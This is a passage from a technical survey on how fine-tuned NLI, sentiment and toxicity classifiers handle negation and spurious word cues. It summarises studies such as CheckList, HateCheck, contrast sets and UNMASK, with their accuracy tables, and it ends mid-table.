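The models had clearly learned some of the correlations. But a model given a single word has no other evidence to use, so leaning towards "contradiction" on "nobody" alone isn't yet misuse. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

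### Why "not" goes with contradictions

The link between negation and contradiction comes largely from how people wrote the data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure for SNLI and MNLI. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely not true. Negating something is a quick way to write the last one. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

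Gururangan and colleagues measured such links with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ].

A word's value is zero when it appears in the class as often as chance predicts, and positive when it appears more often. Each count was increased by 100 so that rare words wouldn't dominate the ranking. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were among the strongest signs of contradiction.

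Researchers then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it couldn't determine whether a hypothesis followed from its premise.

| Test set | Always the most common label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2 | 52.3 |

Negation explains only part of this. In MNLI, each of the five words most indicative of contradiction appears in at most 7.6% of the contradictory hypotheses. Workers also had other habits, such as writing "sleeping" to contradict any activity, or adding a purpose to make a hypothesis neutral.

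To test whether full models benefit from the annotators' habits, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three pre-BERT inference models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI pairs from the training genres, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on these habits. The gap fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, since a contradiction that depends on "nobody" may also be easier for a model that does compare the two sentences.

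Gururangan and colleagues point out that these habits don't make any single example wrong. The "not" in the sentence about the bamboo sticks does make it conflict with the premise. The problem is the mix of examples, and deleting some of them can create a new problem. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains in neutral and entailed hypotheses and predicts those labels instead.

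The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words don't correlate with contradiction in text produced under more natural conditions. A classifier that relied only on negation words would fail on such text, but one that compared the sentences would not.

### Why "not" goes with complaints

Negation is a sign of negative sentiment in reviews, even though reviewers had no instructions to negate anything. Part of the reason is that negators often make positive words negative, but tend to make negative words less negative rather than positive, as Mohammad (2020) describes in *Sentiment Analysis*, a survey of the field. So even if writers negated positive and negative words equally often, "not" would probably occur more in negative texts. Unlike the link in SNLI and MNLI, this one should also hold in other collections of reviews, although its strength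 may vary.

In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) looked for a related bias in how models treat affixal negation (negation by a prefix or suffix, as in "uninteresting" or "effortless"). They cite earlier work for the link between negation and negative sentiment but give no frequencies. They prompted GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Flan-T5 to classify sentences from SST-2 and another set of film reviews. The models classified sentences with affixal negation more accurately when the sentiment was negative than positive.

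The models had the same difficulty with single words. Words with a negative affix can be strong praise, like "incredible", whose prefix once meant "not". The models were almost perfect on negative words with such an affix but did worse on positive and neutral words that had one. LLaMA-2 and Flan-T5 too often labeled the neutral words negative, and GPT-4 often labeled the positive words neutral.

Truong and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards negative sentiment for such words. This is plausible, but they don't report accuracy by class for sentences without affixal negation, and a model that over-predicts "negative" for all sentences would produce the same gap. They also tested prompted models, so the result may not hold for a fine-tuned BERT.

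### Should a single word ever predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues give the strictest definition of a spurious correlation. (They and the other researchers discussed below call a word in the text a "feature", which here means a quantity inside the model.) In what they call a competency problem, no word by itself gives any information about the label:

p(y | word) = 1 / (number of labels), for every word and every label y.

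By this standard, any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. If 80% of the reviews containing "terrible" are negative, that correlation is spurious, as is the one between "not" and the contradiction label.

The argument for this definition is that a competent reader doesn't judge a review by one word. "Amazing" can appear under negation, in sarcasm or in a remark about something else. Reviewers usually use the word as praise, so a model can exploit this correlation without understanding how words combine. A test of understanding therefore has to remove the correlation.

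Gardner and colleagues also model how such correlations arise. Suppose a person draws examples from balanced data but discards a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". Among the remaining examples with "amazing", the share of positive ones is

p(positive | amazing) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.5, this is two thirds. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't bring it back to one half, and it makes the imbalance easier to detect. Their test compares a word's observed share p̂ with the balanced share p₀ over n occurrences:

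z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is one third. Because Gardner and colleagues correct for testing 28,000 words, z must be at least about 5 for a word to count as an artifact. A word with 100 occurrences passes if one label has a share of about 57%. The required share falls to 41% with 1,000 occurrences and 34% with 100,000. The test finds many more artifacts than a ranking by PMI, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to". A significant result is therefore weak evidence of how much a model could gain from the word.

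Editing existing texts can remove these correlations if the edits change the label about half the time. Suppose 80% of the reviews with "amazing" are positive, and editors change other words until every label flips. Then 80% of the edited reviews with "amazing" are negative, and the word is as informative as before. If the edits flip only half the labels, the share becomes 50%. When Gardner and colleagues examined edited IMDB reviews, every edit had changed the label, and the overall pattern of word correlations was much the same as in the original reviews. In a set of yes-or-no questions, where edits changed the label a little under half the time, most of the correlations disappeared.

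This definition is weak for diagnosing a classifier because it doesn't specify what the classifier should do with real reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that the link between "amazing" and praise is useful for classifying reviews accurately. The decision layer adds up pieces of evidence, and a word that predicts the correct label 80% of the time is reasonable evidence as long as other words can outweigh it.

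### Would the label change if the word did?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the strict definition treats different cases the same way. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with praise in restaurant reviews. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine many who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

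He therefore separates two properties. A word is informative if it correlates with the label. The label is invariant to a word if replacing the word would never change the label. He would remove a correlation when the word is informative but the label is invariant to it, as with "pizza". The strongest argument for this view is that the correlation with "pizza" is less likely to hold in new data, because pizza's popularity differs between groups of people, whereas the meaning of "amazing" is fairly stable.

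Eisenstein's toy grammar shows how negation fits in. Each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Here is one possible set of 200 sentences:

| Sentence | Label | Number |
|---|---|---|
| "The pizza is delicious." | Positive | 90 |
| "The pizza isn't disappointing." | Positive | 10 |
| "The pizza is disappointing." | Negative | 70 |
| "The pizza isn't delicious." | Negative | 30 |

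"Isn't" predicts a negative label as well as "delicious" predicts a positive one. Of the 40 sentences with "isn't", 30 are negative, and of the 120 with "delicious", 90 are positive, which is 75% in both cases. Changing either word reverses the label.

Changing the negative sentences to 90 with "is disappointing" and 10 with "isn't delicious" makes "isn't" uninformative, because it then occurs equally often with both labels. Removing "isn't" still reverses the label of every sentence that contains it. "Delicious", however, now predicts praise 90% of the time. Both words are uninformative only if all four sentence types are equally common. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, so Eisenstein concludes that data without any informative words will be vanishingly rare.

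Invariance is a better guide than correlation, but using it requires knowing in advance what can affect the label. This is easy to judge for an actor's name and much harder for most other words. Eisenstein accepts this limit and argues that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task.

Many researchers worry about classifiers relying on "isn't" but not about them relying on "delicious", although neither informativeness nor invariance distinguishes the two words. Eisenstein says that singling out negation needs a further reason. He suggests that one might prefer each word to inform only a few labels across many tasks. That would count against "not", which occurs in texts of every kind, but he doesn't develop the idea.

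### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi and colleagues supply the distinction that matters most for negation. They ask two questions about a word and a label y:

- Probability of necessity (PN): if a text contains the word and has label y, how likely is the label to change when another suitable word replaces it?
- Probability of sufficiency (PS): if a text lacks the word and has a different label, how likely is it to get label y when one adds the word?

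"Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?" defines a word's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is the word's probability of sufficiency for the label. It then divides spurious words by their probability of necessity (PN). A director's name in a film review has low PN and low PS, so it is irrelevant to the label. "Not" in a contradiction has high PN and low PS, so it is necessary but not sufficient. For example, given the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", a reader can't tell that the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction without seeing the word "not".

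To estimate the probability of necessity (PN) on a sample of 20 examples, Joshi and colleagues masked the cue, let RoBERTa fill in a different word and labelled the new text themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for a double exclamation mark that they had added to MNLI as an artificial cue. If 0.8 means 16 out of 20, the true value for negation could plausibly lie between about 0.6 and 0.9, which is still clearly above zero.

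On this account, a model should depend on "not", contrary to the strict definition by Gardner and colleagues. Depending on "not" becomes wrong when the model ignores other words that matter. This can happen because "not" is linked too strongly to negative sentiment in the training data, for example if it appears only in negative reviews. It can also happen with balanced data if the model never learns a construction such as double negation.

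The distinction also changes how to interpret a model after an attempt to remove a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI in the usual way and with four methods meant to weaken shortcut correlations. They then trained a linear classifier to detect negation from each model's final representation. Its accuracy was slightly higher for the four models trained with these methods (87.8% to 89.8%) than for the ordinary model (86.7%).

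If a model needs to represent "not good", it isn't a failure that the "not" can be extracted, since anything that represents the phrase also reveals the word. By contrast, exclamation marks became much harder to extract when Joshi and colleagues balanced the training data, with a measure of how easily they can be extracted falling from 47.6 to 10.2. Two of the other methods hardly changed that measure, so the contrast depends partly on the method.

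A good objection to this account is that, taken strictly, it makes almost every word spurious, because context can override nearly any word. Joshi and colleagues admit this and suggest treating a word as non-spurious as long as its PS is high.

PN also depends on how much a text repeats itself. In "The acting is terrible", replacing "terrible" can easily change the predicted label. In a long review that also calls the film "dull" and "a waste of money", the same replacement doesn't change the label, so "terrible" has a PN near zero, as the director's name would. The word is still evidence, just as each of many identical signals in a decision layer is informative even though no single one is necessary.

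Ravuru and Srivastava take nearly the opposite view to Joshi and colleagues on negation and sentiment words. They argue that sentiment words express the label itself, while negation in an inference task is logically independent of the relation between the sentences. The two claims about negation are compatible if one is about the hypothesis alone and the other is about the hypothesis read with its premise, since a "not" in the hypothesis can decide the relation only in combination with the premise.

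The table applies the accounts to three cases, assuming that each word correlates with the label and that the text doesn't express the same judgement elsewhere.

| Account | "Not" in a review | "Not" in a contradiction | "Terrible" in a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| Eisenstein | Informative, and the label depends on it | Informative, and the label depends on it | Informative, and the label depends on it |
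| Joshi and colleagues | Necessary, not sufficient | Necessary, not sufficient | Often necessary, closer to sufficient |

None of them classifies "not" as a shortcut and "terrible" as legitimate evidence. Whether such a word is a shortcut or evidence depends on how the model combines it with the rest of the text.

Whether a word is a shortcut or evidence determines which test is appropriate. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes invariance tests, which make a change that shouldn't affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make a minimal change that should reverse it. Replacing a director's name is an invariance test, while removing "not" from "not good" is a sensitivity test because it should change a good model's prediction.

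Passing this test doesn't rule out over-reliance on "not", because a model that treats every "not" as a complaint would pass too. Detecting that requires texts that all contain "not" but have different labels, and that differ in other words as well. Joshi and colleagues use word overlap to illustrate the difficulty. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% on those from MNLI and 56.2% on those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs also require understanding passives and other constructions that are rare in MNLI, so unfamiliar grammar may partly explain the low score.

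### What this means for an opposite-sentiment feature

A word cloud of negative words for a feature with a positive decision weight shows only that those words activate the feature. Checking whether the words correlate with the label requires counting how often they appear with each label in the training data. Checking whether they affect the prediction requires testing how they change the full score, and judging whether the classifier misuses them requires knowing how the score should change.

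Suppose the cloud contains "horrible". If the feature detects negated criticism or corrects another feature, its positive weight is appropriate. But the training data might contain many favourable reviews of films about war and disease, from which the model has learned to associate horrible events with good films. That would be a shortcut like "pizza", because a film's subject doesn't determine whether the film is good. The model would then rate bad films about grim subjects too highly.

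One can test for this shortcut by replacing "a horrible war" with "a long war" in plot summaries, an edit that shouldn't change the review's verdict. If the score falls consistently across many reviews, the model is treating the grim description as praise.

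## How often do classifiers misread negated sentences?

Researchers can replace "a horrible war" with "a long war" and see how the score changes without access to the model's features. This is called behavioural or black-box testing, and it works even for commercial services whose models are secret. Researchers choose sentences with known correct labels, run the classifier, and count the wrong answers. The counts are easier to interpret when we know which errors each faulty way of handling "not" would produce.

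### Four phrases and three hypotheses

A sentiment classifier could ignore "not", treat it as one more negative word, or combine it with the word it negates. Each of these behaviors would produce different labels.

| Phrase | Ignores "not" | Treats "not" as negative | Combines the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| "bad" | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| "not good" | Positive | Negative | Negative |
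| "not bad" | Negative | Negative | Positive |

Under all three hypotheses, a classifier should label "good" positive and "bad" negative, so these words serve as a control. A classifier that mislabels "bad" may fail on "not bad" for reasons unrelated to negation. "Not good" separates a classifier that ignores "not" from the other two kinds, and "not bad" separates one that combines the words from the other two.

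A classifier's score shows more than its label about how it handles negation. When "not" is added to "bad", the score stays the same if the classifier ignores "not", falls if it treats "not" as negative, and rises if it combines the two words.

Labels alone can also suggest the wrong explanation of how a classifier handles negation. Suppose a classifier adds fixed weights of +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and −0.5 for "not". It scores "not good" at +0.5 and labels it positive, as if it ignored "not". But it scores "not bad" at −1.5, lower than "bad", because it treats "not" as negative. Another classifier might score "bad" at −1 and "not bad" at −0.2. It combines the words but still labels the phrase negative.

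The test also needs many word pairs, including rare ones.

### Templates for sentiment

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for building such tests on a large scale. A tester writes a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a noun, and lists words for each slot. The software generates a sentence for every combination, such as "I didn't love the food." The tester can also get more words from a language model and sort them into positive, negative and neutral. The failure rate is the percentage of generated sentences that the classifier gets wrong.

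The tests covered three commercial services in November 2019, along with BERT-base and RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on SST-2. The table gives failure rates in percent, with one example for each test. The first row is a control without negation.

| Example and accepted labels | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary." (positive) | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
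| "The food is not poor." (positive or neutral) | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." (positive or neutral) | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." (negative) | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "This aircraft is not private." (neutral) | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

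BERT made no errors on the control and few on sentences like "The food is not poor." In most of those sentences, it evidently didn't just ignore "not" or treat it as negative. But it failed on 84.8% of the sentences with the negation at the end. A classifier's ability to combine "not" with another word can therefore depend on the sentence's construction.

RoBERTa-base is about the same size and was fine-tuned on the same data, yet it failed on only 7.2% of the sentences with a final negation. The two models differ mainly in their pre-training, which probably explains most of the gap.

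A neutral answer passes the "not poor" test but fails the "Tuesday" test. The commercial services failed the "Tuesday" test nearly 100% of the time, and many of those failures may be neutral answers. The last row is weak evidence about BERT and RoBERTa, because both learned only two labels. Ribeiro and colleagues counted their output as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds.

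These failures are hard to see on an ordinary test set. About 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain some negation, and BERT labelled 91.5% of those correctly, compared with 92.7% of all sentences. For RoBERTa, the figures were 93.9% and 94.8%. Many reviews, unlike the templates, probably contain other words that indicate the sentiment, so the classifier can label them correctly without interpreting the negation.

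The templates' change of subject from film reviews to airlines could also have hurt both models, but their near-perfect scores on the control suggest that it wasn't the main problem.

### Negated hate and hateful negation

For toxicity, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 29 tests with 3,728 short texts. They chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Five trained annotators labelled each text, and the researchers removed a text if fewer than four agreed with its intended label.

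One test contains hateful statements that use negation, such as the claim that a group's "lives do not matter". Another contains harmless statements that negate something hateful, such as "No immigrant deserves to die." The template is used with each of seven group names, so a classifier's response to one name can't determine the whole result.

The researchers fine-tuned one BERT-base model on about 25,000 tweets and another on about 100,000 tweets from a different dataset. They also tested two moderation services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective in December 2020 and Two Hat's SiftNinja in January 2021. This table gives accuracy in percent, not failure rates.

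| Test | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate that uses negation | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate (harmless) | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Praise of a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |

SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate, but it labelled almost everything harmless and caught only 9.0% of the hateful texts overall, so the score isn't evidence that it handles negation. The BERT model trained on fewer tweets called nearly 80% of neutral statements such as "I live with two immigrants" hateful, so the group's name, rather than the negation, may explain most of its errors on negated hate.

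Perspective labelled 84.1% of the neutral statements correctly but only 3.8% of the negated hateful ones. It apparently responded to words such as "die" and "suffer" even when they were negated.

This result alone could come from a classifier that ignores negation or from one that treats it as a sign of hate. In the other rows, Perspective labelled 46.0% of the praise as hateful, but 96.4% of the positive statements that negation had turned into hate. It therefore seems to have treated negation as a sign of hate, much like a sentiment classifier that treats "not" as negative. These two percentages are only loosely comparable, because the sentences in the two tests differ in more than the negation.

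### Small edits to real reviews

Template sentences are short and artificial. An alternative is to edit real reviews just enough to change the correct label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call the edited versions of a text its contrast set. They recommend that experts write the edits without looking at a model's answers, so that the set isn't just a collection of one model's mistakes.

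In one example from a negative IMDB review, "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" becomes "creates a deep connection with the audience" in the edited version. Both versions begin with "Hardly one to be faulted for his ambition", so the negation cue "hardly" can't determine the label by itself.

BERT scored 93.8% on the original IMDB reviews and 84.2% on 488 edited ones. People scored 94.3% and 93.9% on samples of at least 100 reviews each, so the edited reviews weren't noticeably harder for them.

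BERT labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of the pairs and made at least one error in the other 22.2%. Its error rates on the original reviews (6.2%) and the edited ones (15.8%) add up to nearly the same figure, 22.0%. If these figures come from the same reviews, BERT almost never got both versions wrong, so in nearly every pair with an error it gave both versions the same label, even though the edit had reversed the review's verdict.

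Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers edit enough IMDB reviews for both training and testing. The workers had to reverse each review's sentiment, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The words workers removed most often when making a negative review positive included "never" and "nothing".

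The table shows BERT-base's accuracy in percent after training on different mixtures.

| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and their edited versions | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 93.2 | 93.9 |

Replacing half the original training reviews with the same number of edited ones raised accuracy on edited reviews by 9 points and lowered it on original reviews by 1.7 points. Adding the edited reviews to 19,000 originals did not lower accuracy on original reviews. The method works because words that the editors leave alone, such as "horror" or "romantic", appear in both the original review and its edited version, which have opposite labels, so these words stop predicting the label.

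Some of the gain could come from learning how the editors write. A BERT model could tell edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time. But compared with training on 3,400 original reviews, the mixed training also raised accuracy on unedited text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

A simpler classifier that adds up word weights, trained on the 1,700 originals, fell from 80.0% accuracy on original reviews to 51.0% on edited ones, about the level of guessing. BERT's much smaller drop suggests that it relied less on individual words. Most edits in both sets also replace adjectives or add phrases, so the scores measure sensitivity to sentiment changes in general, not to negation alone.

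### Inference classifiers tested in 2025

More recent work on negation in fine-tuned classifiers has focused on inference. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) tested BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, MNLI and RTE, a small inference dataset with two classes. They used extra pairs from Hossain and colleagues (2020), who negated the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, then labelled the results by hand.

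They also tried to improve the models with more training before fine-tuning. The more effective of their two training tasks uses pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences, such as "The computer screen stayed blank" and "It didn't display any images." A program adds or removes a negation in the second sentence, which in this example becomes "It displayed some images." The model learns to tell the real continuation from the altered one. The procedure requires no human labels, and 96 of the 100 alterations the researchers checked were correct.

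The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest of the four models. "Ordinary" pairs come from the datasets' own development sets.

| Model and dataset | All ordinary pairs | Ordinary pairs with negation | Newly negated pairs | Newly negated, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (110 million parameters), RTE | 64.6 | 53.7 | 52.7 | 74.5 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 89.9 | 89.4 | 44.8 | 47.4 |
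| BERT-base, MNLI | 84.5 | 84.3 | 63.5 | 65.0 |
| RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters), RTE | 83.4 | 92.7 | 84.7 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI | 93.1 | 93.1 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 90.6 | 90.7 | 69.9 | 69.9 |

On SNLI, RoBERTa-large is as accurate on ordinary pairs with negation as on ordinary pairs overall, but 37 points less accurate on the newly negated pairs. According to Hossain and colleagues, this is because removing the negation from an ordinary pair often doesn't change the correct label. This could also be why errors found with templates don't show up on the SST-2 validation sentences.

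Extra training barely reduces the gap on SNLI and MNLI. BERT-base gains 22 points on RTE, but part of that gain may come from predicting "no entailment" more often by default. Adding "not" to one sentence usually breaks an entailment, so that change would raise accuracy on these pairs even if the model handled negation no better.

In another test, classifiers decide whether a sentence answers a question. They are graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. BERT-base scored 0.88 on all the examples with negation, but 0.65 on those where the negation affects the answer. The extra training raised the second score to 0.85. Almost all scores on this subset are multiples of 0.05, so it probably contains very few examples.

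CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions about passages with negation, is a stricter test. Each passage appears in its original form and in three edited versions: one that rephrases the negation, one that changes its scope and one that removes it. RoBERTa-large answered 64.9% of the questions correctly, but it got all four versions right only 29.6% of the time. The extra training raised the figures to 68.0% and 34.0%.

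### Does training on "unhappy" help more than training on "not"?

In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) extended this approach to 214 negation cues. They trained models to predict from one sentence whether the next one contains a negation. They built separate training sets for words with negating affixes such as "uncomfortable", single-word cues such as "not", and multiword cues such as "no longer".

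RoBERTa-large improved most with the affixal cues, from 54.1% to 68.0% on CondaQA. Tan and Blanco report this 13.9-point increase as a 25.8% gain, which is relative to the starting score.

Even the 13.9-point gain overstates the effect of training on negation. The earlier study measured 64.9% for the same model before extra training, and both studies finished at about 68%. Tan and Blanco also trained the model on an ordinary next-sentence task using text without negation, and it reached 63.9%, which accounts for about 10 of the 13.9 points. They conclude that such generic training doesn't help, which is true of their other models but not of this one.

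Affixal cues also had a small advantage in a fairer comparison, with six cues of each kind and the same number of examples per cue. RoBERTa-large scored 66.4% on affixal cues, 66.1% on single words and 65.8% on longer expressions. The differences were bigger for BERT-large, which scored 47.9%, 44.3% and 46.0%, respectively.

The study's lowest score was on NMoNLI, an inference benchmark in which negation reverses the direction of entailment. "She is holding a rose" entails "She is holding a flower", but "She is not holding a flower" entails "She is not holding a rose." BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on SNLI, each scored 6.0%. Random guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the classifiers were consistently wrong, as they would be if they ignored "not".

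Extra training on negation raised the best score to only 21.5%, while fine-tuning on the benchmark's own examples gave over 99%. The models can easily learn this use of "not" but evidently don't learn it from SNLI.

Both studies show that fine-tuned models of this size still misread negation in inference tasks. Neither tests a sentiment or toxicity classifier, so the failure rates can't be applied to film reviews or online comments.

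### What the answers cannot show

A wrong label doesn't show what caused it. A sentiment classifier may mislabel "not bad" because it has no feature for negated criticism, because that feature has too small a decision weight, or because an attention head fails to bring "not" and "bad" together. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give only indirect evidence about causes. Their two BERT models have the same architecture but scored 20.6% and 58.7% on neutral mentions of groups. This gap suggests that the training data caused the difference, but it doesn't show what in the data was responsible.

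Correct answers on these tests are also limited evidence that a classifier handles negation well. Gardner and colleagues say their contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because the sets can reveal that a classifier fails but can't confirm that it would handle other sentences correctly. The HateCheck texts average about nine words, and real reviews contain constructions that short templates leave out.

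*SYNTHEVAL* (2024) includes a template for double negation, with sentences such as "It isn't true that this book isn't nice." The correct label is positive, but a classifier that ignores both negations would also choose it because of the word "nice". Passing this test is therefore meaningful only if the classifier also labels "This book isn't nice" as negative.

Irony can reverse a sentence's sentiment without any negation cue. One editor in Kaushik and colleagues' study turned praise into mockery partly by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks. In other sentences, the sentiment depends on whether the reader wants the thing that is missing. When Microsoft's sentiment team tried CheckList, they suggested testing "There was no AC", which is a complaint although it contains no negative adjective. "There was no delay" has the same form but is positive.

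Long scope is hard to test, even by asking a model directly. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave two generative models ten worked examples and asked them to identify the scope of a negation in review sentences. Qwen3-4B was right 76.0% of the time when it copied out the words in the scope, 32.6% when it gave only the last word, and never when it had to mark each token with a 0 or a 1. These scores depend on how well a model can produce the required format as well as how well it recognises scope. A classifier that outputs only a sentiment label avoids the formatting problem, but its output doesn't directly show which words it treated as negated.

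## How can one show that the model relies on a particular cue?

To show that a classifier relies on a cue, one has to change the cue, keep the rest of the text's meaning the same, and see whether the prediction changes. A strong correlation between the cue and the label in the training data isn't enough.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model fine-tuned on SNLI ignores the premises. They fine-tuned one RoBERTa model on the hypotheses alone and another on the full pairs. The hypothesis-only model labelled 70% of the test pairs correctly, so the full model could have learned to ignore the premises. They then took 300 pairs that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises, but not the hypotheses, so that the correct labels changed.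 A model that used only the hypotheses would have kept most of the old labels. The full model gave the new label about 73% of the time.

Its success rate ranged from 90% when contradictions became entailments to 42% when neutral pairs did. The model evidently uses the premises, but cues in the hypothesis sometimes still determine its prediction. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and reports that models may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. Each cue therefore needs its own test on each model.

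### Finding cues that correlate with a label

Ravuru and Srivastava automated such tests in a procedure called UNMASK. GPT-4o, a language model, first reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't necessary for the task. For each pattern, it writes a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. The code for the negation pattern, for example, returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, such as "no", "not", "never" or "don't".

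GPT-4o produced 625 candidate patterns from 5,000 MNLI pairs, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. A pattern's code is a better guide to what it detects than its name is. For example, the pattern "contradictory absolutes" is true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", whether or not the sentences contradict each other.

The next step measures how strongly each pattern correlates with each label, using the odds ratio. The odds of a label are the number of texts with that label divided by the number without it. The odds ratio compares the odds among texts that match the pattern with the odds among texts that don't. These counts for 1,500 pairs fit the published rates for the negation pattern:

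| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 158 | 139 |
| No negation word | 342 | 861 |

The odds of a contradiction are 158/139 = 1.14 with a negation word and 342/861 = 0.40 without one, so the odds ratio is 2.86. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no correlation.

Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of counts at least this uneven if the pattern and the label were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 tests, and up to about 26 could have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which lowers the threshold so that no more than 5% of the accepted correlations should be false on average. They run these tests on 70% of the data and keep a pattern only if it is significant again on the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts. From these, they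 select ten patterns by a score that combines the odds ratio, the share of texts matching the pattern that have the label, and the share of texts with the label that match the pattern.

### Removing the cue and keeping the label

The procedure starts, before any text is edited, with examples where the cue suggests the wrong label, such as neutral pairs with a negation word. If a model relies on negation words, it should classify these pairs as contradictions more often than it does pairs without such words. All ten MNLI patterns passed this screening on both BERT and RoBERTa. The result is only suggestive, because pairs with negation words may also differ from other pairs in ways that make them look like contradictions.

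The main test uses counterfactual edits. GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. A program runs the pattern's code to confirm that it is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each accepted edit, the procedure computes

Δp = P(label | edited text) − P(label | original text),

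where the label is the one that correlates with the cue. (The printed formula has the edited text in both terms, but the description makes the order clear.) If a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 before the edit and 0.80 after it, Δp is −10 percentage points. The correct label is the same for both versions, so Δp should be close to zero for a model that doesn't rely on the cue.

A pattern counts as verified if the average Δp is below −3 points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The test divides the average change by its standard error:

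t = average Δp / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the changes and n is the number of pairs.

*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses "causal concept effect" to mean the average change in a prediction when one changes a single property of the texts. UNMASK estimates a narrower version of this effect. On MNLI, the texts it edits all contain the cue and already have the label that goes with it, so the result may not match the effect of adding the cue to other texts. A drop shows that the model uses the cue, but this use isn't necessarily a mistake.

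### Ten patterns in MNLI

By this test, BERT relies on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The conclusion was the same for each pattern in three training runs of each model. The Δp values in the table appear to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's changes were below 3 points for the three patterns verified only on BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Δp | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
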